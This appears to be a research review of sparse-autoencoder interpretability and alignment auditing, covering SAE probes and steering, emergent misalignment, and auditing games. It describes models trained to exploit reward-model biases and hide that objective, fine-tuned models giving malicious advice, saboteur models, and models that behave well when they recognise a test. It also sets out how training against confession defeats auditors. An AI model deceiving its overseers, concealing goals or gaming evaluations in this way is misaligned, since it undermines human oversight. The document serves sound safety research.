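The SAE classifiers used the latents instead of the raw activations. A classifier with a single latent could not fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had predicted the opposite, assuming that a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

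The team suspected the problem was that its SAEs, which came from Gemma Scope, had been trained on text without chat replies. Training them further on real chats closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the project, one of the best latents for separating the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. Only the Alpaca prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the collections without recognising harm. The team cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too and so made the comparison a little unfair to the SAEs.

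After this experiment, Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. They said the experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had found similar shortfalls, researchers had identified faults such as absorption, and clear successes were rare and mostly on contrived tasks. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but kept them as one tool among others.

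### Why a general dictionary loses

An SAE discards some of the information in an activation. If a probe reads along a direction w, and the activation x is the SAE's reconstruction x̂ plus an error e, then

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

and a classifier that sees only the reconstruction loses the last term. To measure the loss, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructions. AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training pushes an SAE to keep whatever accounts for most of the variation in general text, and a direction can matter little there and a lot for detecting harmful requests.

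The target may also be spread over many latents. Suppose harmful intent is the sum of 100 equally important, unrelated properties, and a perfect SAE has a latent for each. The score from a classifier that can use only 20 of these latents would have a correlation of √(20/100), or about 0.45, with the full sum, while a linear probe can use all 100 properties.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a related objection in the discussion of the results. He expected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give classifiers that generalise better. He thought the experiment had tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Smith and colleagues had raised a similar doubt, since what counts as "harmful intent" may depend on the judgement of whoever labels the data.

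Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the gap counted against SAEs either way, because people would want them to find harmful intent. Marks's objection weakens the experiment as evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, but it does not affect the result for reconstructions, because the probes on reconstructions could use everything the SAE had kept and still did worse.

### Probing on 113 datasets

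Harmful intent could have been an unlucky choice of target, so a broader test was needed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether an athlete played basketball, or whether a tweet was happy. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

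For each task, they ran the texts through the model and took the activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual form of linear probe. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already has other methods available. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoided the bias of trying many SAEs on each task and reporting only the best. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

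They had expected SAEs to do better when labels give a classifier less guidance. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%, and flipped up to half the labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the test used French translations. The best latent, which an automated system had labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English and 0.64 on French. It did not activate on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond to descriptions in other languages, so researchers have to test how well each latent generalises.

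An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes when the classifier used each latent's highest value across the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% previously. The figure fell to 8.7% after they added a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising SAE results disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

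Baselines could also match the SAEs at finding faults in data. In a dataset for telling human from AI-written text, one SAE latent scored 0.82 although it responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers were also able to trace the problem to punctuation by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

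The clearest result in favour of SAEs came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences and disagreed with about 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, a single latent was much more accurate than the linear probe, because the probe had learned from the faulty labels and the SAE was trained without them. An SAE may therefore help when the labels are systematically wrong, though a person still has to notice that the latent is more accurate than the labels.

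Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from the previous two years. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers did not reject SAEs as a whole, and acknowledged that probing is only a stand-in for general usefulness.

### Steering a model on AxBench

Steering was a more promising use, since the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had made it famous. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for detecting a concept in text and for making a model include it in its answers. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, which should have favoured the SAEs because each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

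For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, some containing the concept and some not. The detection test also included harder examples that used a related word in a different sense. If the concept was river banks, for instance, a harder example might mention a savings bank.

In the steering test, the Gemma model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to insert the concept. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

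score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

This penalizes a method that succeeds on one measure by failing on another. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, while scores of 2, 2 and 0 combine to 0. Repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in reply to a cooking question would therefore score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
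| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting here means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or telling the Gemma model to include it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation when the concept is absent from the average when it is present, which takes a few lines of code.

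Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from using the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledged that part of the poor performance arose because Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. But choosing latents this way did not improve steering.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model adds a = (1, 0) to its activation when a concept is present, and b = (0.8, 0.6) when an unrelated property is present. A detector can ignore the unrelated property by projecting the activation onto w = (0.6, −0.8), which is orthogonal to b. But w is about 1.67·a − 1.33·b, so adding w to the activation adds the concept and subtracts a large amount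 of the unrelated property. An SAE detects with an encoder direction and steers with a separate decoder direction, which may be why it steered better than the probe.

Prompting had an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The comparison is still fair for someone who just wants a model to mention baseball. The advantage matters more for safety work, where a jailbreak may override an instruction, a case AxBench did not test.

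### A retest in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would make SAE steering work. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They filtered out rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

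Steering with these latents reached about the same AxBench score as LoRA on several forums, much better than the SAE scores in the original study but still below prompting. As a check, steering with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels gave poor scores like the original ones. Filtering latents by their effects on the output made little difference, so a latent that reliably detected a topic usually promoted it too.

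The improvement is real, but the new test is easier. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the dictionary and kept the topics for which it had a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on their topics than on the original concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the new topics. Anyone with enough tagged posts to choose a latent could use them to compute a difference in means.

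Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as a controlled form of damage to the model and think it has limited use in products. They consider it useful in research for testing the labels given to latents.

SAEs did worse in a separate comparison in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. The task was to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language, and the score combined the language and the relevance of the answer. A difference in means on the activations scored 84.5, and the same method on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying a well-tuned probe, or a direction taken straight from the activations, before trying an SAE.

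### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The OpenAI study began with an effect that nobody had a good explanation for. Jan Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on code with security holes. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

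Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that emergent misalignment does not require training on code. They generated 6,000 user requests in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. They asked each model 44 questions from outside its training and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned.

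Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the normal one. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. Such training gives the model only a score for each answer, so it had no misaligned text to copy. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that training had drawn on something the model already represented.

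Their more realistic tests showed weaker effects. Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona latent

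Wang and colleagues suspected that a change inside the model connected bad car advice to bank robbery. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training, since they expected the relevant representations to have formed then. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, a method called *model diffing*:

1. Run both versions on the 44 test questions and record the average value of every latent.
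2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these in turn and see which ones change the amount of misalignment.
4. Read the texts that most activate the remaining latents to find out what they represent.

The researchers named the ten remaining latents by their places in the ranking. Latent 10, which they labelled "toxic persona", had the strongest control over misalignment. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. In both cases the researchers limited the strength of the intervention so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

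The suppression result is more convincing than the result of adding the latents. The researchers chose the ten latents because adding them caused misalignment on these same questions, so adding them was bound to cause it again, but they did not choose them for repairing the fine-tuned models. The ten latents also worked across models trained on different kinds of bad advice, which is some evidence of a shared cause.

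The toxic persona latent could also serve as a warning sign. Its average rise in activity separated the misaligned models in the study from the others, and the most relevant latents were consistent enough to do this on a single question. In some cases the latent's activity rose before sampled answers showed any misbehaviour. Such a warning would be useful during training, but researchers need to know in advance which latent to watch.

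Training on about 200 benign examples was enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Other repairs took a few hundred, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. The fix did not require the SAE, and a developer who noticed the misbehaviour could have applied it without knowing about personas.

Step 3 of the method was necessary because a latent can become more active without affecting the answer. OpenAI's later work on debugging misaligned answers used *latent attribution*, which estimates each latent's effect on a particular answer. If a latent has value z and direction d, and g is the gradient of the answer's score (how fast the score changes as each number in the activation changes), the estimate is z·(d·g). One forward and one backward pass through the model can produce this estimate for every latent, whereas steering needs a separate experiment for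 each. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the latent's value, so researchers still need steering to confirm it.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile such successes with the negative results. In the probing study and AxBench, researchers had chosen the concept in advance, such as basketball players to detect or the Golden Gate Bridge to steer towards, and many methods can act on a concept once it has been named. SAEs have done well when the task is to discover the concept, as when Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku was representing a possible rhyme before it wrote the line.

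A concept counts as unknown in this sense if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. In one example, Peng and colleagues ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. An SAE trained on headlines supplies a long list of candidates, such as mentions of protests or "how to" instructions, and a researcher can test which ones correlate with clicks. A linear probe could also predict clicks, but it would not list the reasons. Peng and colleagues don't claim SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite some recent positive results there.

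The distinction fits the evidence fairly well, but simple baselines matched SAEs at finding faults in datasets, which counts against its second half. Kantamneni and colleagues had not known about the full stops in advance, and an ordinary probe could lead them to the same discovery because they already had two labelled groups of texts to compare. They noted that a probe gives one broad direction, while an SAE can separate several independent ones.

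Marks pointed to an in-between case, in which people know which concept is causing trouble but have no data that isolates it. In one of his experiments, a classifier had learned to use gender to guess a person's profession from a biography. He and his co-workers removed the latents that a human reviewer judged to be about gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thought the general approach could solve problems that almost no other method could. Another commenter doubted that such problems would arise in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

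The claim that SAEs are useful for discovery is also weaker than the one that first attracted many people to them. Nanda said the early hopes were that SAEs would find unknown problems, represent them crisply, and ideally split activations up completely. He thought only the first still looked promising. Marks compared SAEs to a fancy form of clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and agreed that people who had seen them as a step towards enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

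### Would a simpler comparison have found the persona?

The obvious alternative to OpenAI's method is to skip the SAE and subtract one set of activations from the other. Let v be the average activation of the fine-tuned model on the test questions minus the average of the original model. If latent i has direction dᵢ and its average value rose by Δᵢ, then

v = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + (the change in the SAE's average error)

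The plain difference therefore contains the toxic persona direction, mixed with everything else that fine-tuning changed. The SAE splits this mixture into separate terms, and steering shows which ones matter.

Steering with v itself would quite possibly have worked. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a single direction from one misaligned model's activations, found without an SAE, to remove misbehaviour from models trained on other data. On AxBench, too, a difference in means steered better than SAE latents. A researcher could then have checked where v was most active in a large collection of text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probe.

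Interpreting v would have been harder than interpreting a latent, because v may combine a persona with a change of subject, a change of style and some loss of coherence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses OpenAI's method to trace misalignment back to training data, and compares latents in a way that cancels shifts due only to the subject of the training. The same subtraction would work on raw activations, but it would leave one blended direction, whereas the SAE gave ten candidates with separate effects.

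After training that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy persona", and other models mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT". Anyone reading this reasoning could have guessed that a persona was involved. GPT-4o doesn't write such reasoning before it answers, so for that model the SAE provided a hypothesis that researchers couldn't have found by reading its reasoning.

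Later users of the method have started with that hypothesis. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* ranks the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field, and then people choose among them by reading the labels. They favour latents with labels about jailbreaks, uncensored characters, deception and mockery, along with suppressed latents for refusal and empathy. This is a sensible way to find more of what OpenAI found, but it would probably miss a cause of misbehaviour whose label sounded harmless.

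## Auditing games with a planted hidden objective

When OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona latent, they had no complete list of the model's faults, so they could not tell whether their method had missed any. Every search for unknown faults has this problem. If an audit finds nothing, the auditors cannot tell whether the model has no hidden fault or they overlooked one.

An *auditing game* gets around this by planting a fault. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and a second group investigates the model without knowing what the first group did. The first group can then score the second group's answer. Researchers can also compare tools by giving different ones to different auditors and counting how many find the fault with each one. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) likens the games to the capture-the-flag contests that computer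 security experts use for practice.

### Training a model to please its grader

Marks and many colleagues at Anthropic ran the game that later work builds on. Developers usually train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a second network that has learned to score answers as people would. A chatbot can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. The researchers made up 52 such mistakes, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes.

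They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in stages:

1. They trained it on documents, written by a language model, that presented the 52 biases as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.
3. They tested whether it also exploited the other five, which it had read about but never practised.
4. They trained it not to reveal why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

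The model had practised exploiting 47 of the 52 biases, but it also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than 47 separate habits.

### What the four teams found

Four teams of researchers investigated the model, and three of them received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. Only the three teams with the data answered correctly.

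Some clues came from talking to the model, which rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer in the style of a private notepad, it sometimes continued by noting that it should not mention reward models. Anthropic describes finding the small set of training documents from stage 1 as the decisive step. A team with those documents could read the 52 biases in them or ask the model to list what it knew about the biases.

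The best-performing team found the documents with an SAE after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", checked which latents were active, and read the training texts that activated them most. For one latent, these texts were about the biases of reward models.

### The SAE and the search engine

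The SAE supplied the winning clue, but a much simpler tool could have supplied it too. The researchers at first thought they had extracted something that the model represented internally but would not output. They then tried *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the documents just as well with the same sentence as the query. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so searching for that subject was enough.

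The SAE also depended on the training data, because the texts that revealed the latent's meaning were the model's own training documents. In effect, the SAE was an index to those documents. With other texts, the latent might have been harder to recognise.

The SAE did better in another test, which was to explain why the model had put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text just returns more recipes. Among the latents active while the model wrote the recipe, the researchers found some for cooking, as expected, but also some for reward model biases. Turning the bias latents on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate, so the SAE helped explain the behaviour without anyone having to guess that reward model biases were involved. However, the researchers already knew the answer when they ran this test, and Anthropic says its work does not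 establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

Having the model write the user's side of a conversation was another way past its secrecy. The researchers had trained it to hide its objective only when it wrote as the assistant. When it wrote both sides, its user turns sometimes included questions directly about that objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model with the planted objective for outside researchers in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Anthropic has since tried natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, on the same objective.

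### Replacing the auditors with agents

A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the hidden objective. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposed using language models as auditors, since researchers can start hundreds of them from the same state and give each group different tools.

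One of Anthropic's agents investigated the model with the planted objective using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Its main weakness was settling on an early hypothesis and sticking to it. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed with further questions.

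Anthropic reports that interpretability and semantic search were both key to the agents' success. That success, like the human teams', is therefore attributable to both the SAE and a tool that can only search the training data.

Two other agents had tasks other than finding a hidden goal. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held many conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

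Anthropic notes that it developed and tested the investigating agent on the same game, which may have inflated the scores. It also warns that agents fail in ways people do not, such as losing track of their own findings during a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a person, and vice versa.

### AuditBench

A single model with a planted behaviour is a narrow basis for judging tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others are rare, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only users who work at Anthropic.

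Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted it by training on either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described it. To discourage confession, the milder method used only examples of good, unrevealing answers, while the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

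The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end, it gave ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard. Each configuration had 16 runs on every audited model.

*Black-box* tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* tools look at or change its activations. The black-box tools let the agent write the start of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue raw text outside any chat (text completion). In the *scaffolded* versions, a second model wrote many different prompts for the tool, ran them and returned the results.

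| Tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

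The other white-box tools were SAEs, a second kind of steering, the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). On models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with KTO. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

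SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. With only chat, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw latents about AI governance and regulation, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

The SAE tool was limited by its public dictionary, which Goodfire had trained for the original Llama model, so a concept that fine-tuning added or changed might have had no latent of its own. The tool also listed the latents active on 50 general prompts, which may not have involved the hidden behaviour. An auditor who first noticed something odd, as in the omelette example, could instead have looked at the latents active at that moment.

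### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Agents often left useful tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When agents did use prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

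Noisy tools also wasted the agent's effort. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's reports put about a third as many questions of their own to the model, and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found.

Finally, agents could draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One planted model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Interpreting a list of latents takes some idea of what to look for, which an auditor searching for unknown faults doesn't have.

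These rankings depend heavily on how well each tool was built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new version of honesty steering succeeded on about 83 to 91% of runs on the document-trained models, compared with 35 to 39% for the original. That roughly matches the best black-box tool's earlier results on those models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents an add-on that gets a model to describe behaviours it has learned, and reports better results than every tool in the original study. SAEs may also have room for improvement, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already put theirs through several rounds of filtering. The gap has not closed in general, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites later work in which activation oracles gave interpretability agents no clear gain.

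### Reference feature atlases

An auditor who wants to use SAEs usually has to train and label a new dictionary for every model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed in July 2026 to do most of that work once. They train one dictionary on four models together, so that each latent has the same meaning in all four. For a text x, the encoder combines the activations h₁ to h₄ of these panel models into one set of latents, z, and each model has its own decoder:

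z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

ĥᵢ = Dᵢ z

To audit a new model, the researcher runs it and the panel on the same text and fits only a new decoder, D⋆, which predicts the new model's activation h⋆ from z. The rest is

r = h⋆ − D⋆ z

and a second, smaller SAE splits r into latents. The idea is that whatever the new model shares with the panel goes into the first part, and whatever is peculiar to it, such as a planted objective, ends up in r, where it does not have to compete with ordinary features for a latent.

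Wu and Che built two such atlases from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, leaving Mistral out of one and Qwen out of the other. They planted three objectives in each left-out model: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the latents of r by how much more active each was on answers that showed the objective than on ordinary answers. A latent for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best matching latent from an ordinary SAE came 12th, and the best from a crosscoder trained on a pair of models came ninth. Suppressing six of the directions in r cut the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, though it sometimes made the answers generic.

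This task is much easier than the games above. The ranking needs transcripts in which the model already shows the hidden objective, and anyone reading a transcript that recommends Lunaria Mousse could identify the objective without a latent. The result shows that the method can neatly isolate a known change, and the method would be more useful to an auditor who had noticed a problem and wanted to locate its cause. An auditor who read the top 20 latents would also have found the right one with either of the older methods.

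The remainder also contains much that is not peculiar to the model. The atlases explained only 41% of the variance in Mistral and 27% in Qwen, and even in the models they were trained on, they explained 47 to 69%. Wu and Che argue that the gap for Qwen is mostly real, because the atlas that included Qwen explained 47% of Qwen's variance.

Wu and Che also tried the method on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen's remainder contained latents about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. They chose one set of political prompts that Qwen always refused and another on which it always took a law-and-order line. Suppressing these latents lowered the refusal rate to 64% and the law-and-order rate to 42%, and left 100 answers on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and recipes essentially unchanged. Nobody knew beforehand which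 behaviours there were to find, so this test cannot show how much the method missed. The finding also depends on the panel, since a fault shared by all the panel models would look normal, and a panel that included models more like Qwen might have absorbed the same latents.

### From planted faults to natural ones

The results above matter for safety only if tools that find planted faults also find faults that arise by accident, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the original models, using text unrelated to the training. From the differences, an interpretability agent could work out what the training had been about, and it did much better than agents that could only question the model. Training on one narrow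 subject seems to leave traces even when the model processes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues think these traces are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of data, and they advise anyone planting a fault to mix in as much unrelated data as possible.

Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limits of AuditBench. Half the conversations used to train their conversation-trained models were ordinary, and those models proved much harder to audit than the document-trained ones. For the hardest combination, conversation training with KTO, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. If natural faults are more like the ones in these models, the leading tools may lose most of their advantage.

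Planted faults make both white-box and black-box tools look better than natural faults would. Scaffolded text completion, a black-box tool, was best on models trained on documents, probably because it asks the model to continue a document, which may well be one that describes the secret. Anthropic made a similar point about its own game, where a small part of the training data explained the whole fault, which auditors cannot expect of a real model. Nobody has measured which kind of tool would lose more of its advantage on natural faults, so we can't conclude that white-box tools, which already did poorly, would compare even worse on them.

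A planted fault may also be weaker than its description. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller base model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a weaker test, checking that all their Llama models showed their behaviours more than the original did. An auditor who misses a fault that rarely appears has not necessarily failed.

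In most games, the auditors also know that there is something to find. In January 2026, Anthropic tested a more realistic case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues), mixing three models trained to sabotage its work with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's audits of real releases, had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He got all five right by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence in single transcripts was lost in the summaries.

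The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide, and they note that a subtler saboteur, or one that recognised it was being tested, would be harder to catch. But the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the game harder than a real audit in that respect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

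The detection rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of faults, as the best AuditBench tool did on average, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%. For natural faults, nobody knows which detection rate is closer.

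## Interpretability in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Unlike in an auditing game, nobody knows the right answer before a real release. A model may also behave well only because something about a test reveals that it is a test. Anthropic has used interpretability largely to study this second problem, and it reports the results in *system cards*, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests.

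### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) includes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The auditors started from a pattern in the ordinary tests. As training went on, the model more often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely took harmful actions when it did. The auditors could have excluded transcripts with such remarks, but the model might also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, which researchers call *unverbalised evaluation awareness*.

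The auditors trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early snapshot of the model (a copy saved partway through training) with the final version, much as OpenAI did to find the toxic persona latent. The texts used for the comparison included *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On the honeypots, the activation of a latent for fake or suspicious content rose more than that of any other, and a latent for machine-generated text was also among the ten largest increases. The auditors recorded activations only on the honeypot prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the rise.

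They then suppressed directions related to testing while the model worked. Ten came from the SAE, mostly with labels about fakery, fiction and simulation. Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is being tested and one stating that it is having a conversation.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
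|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

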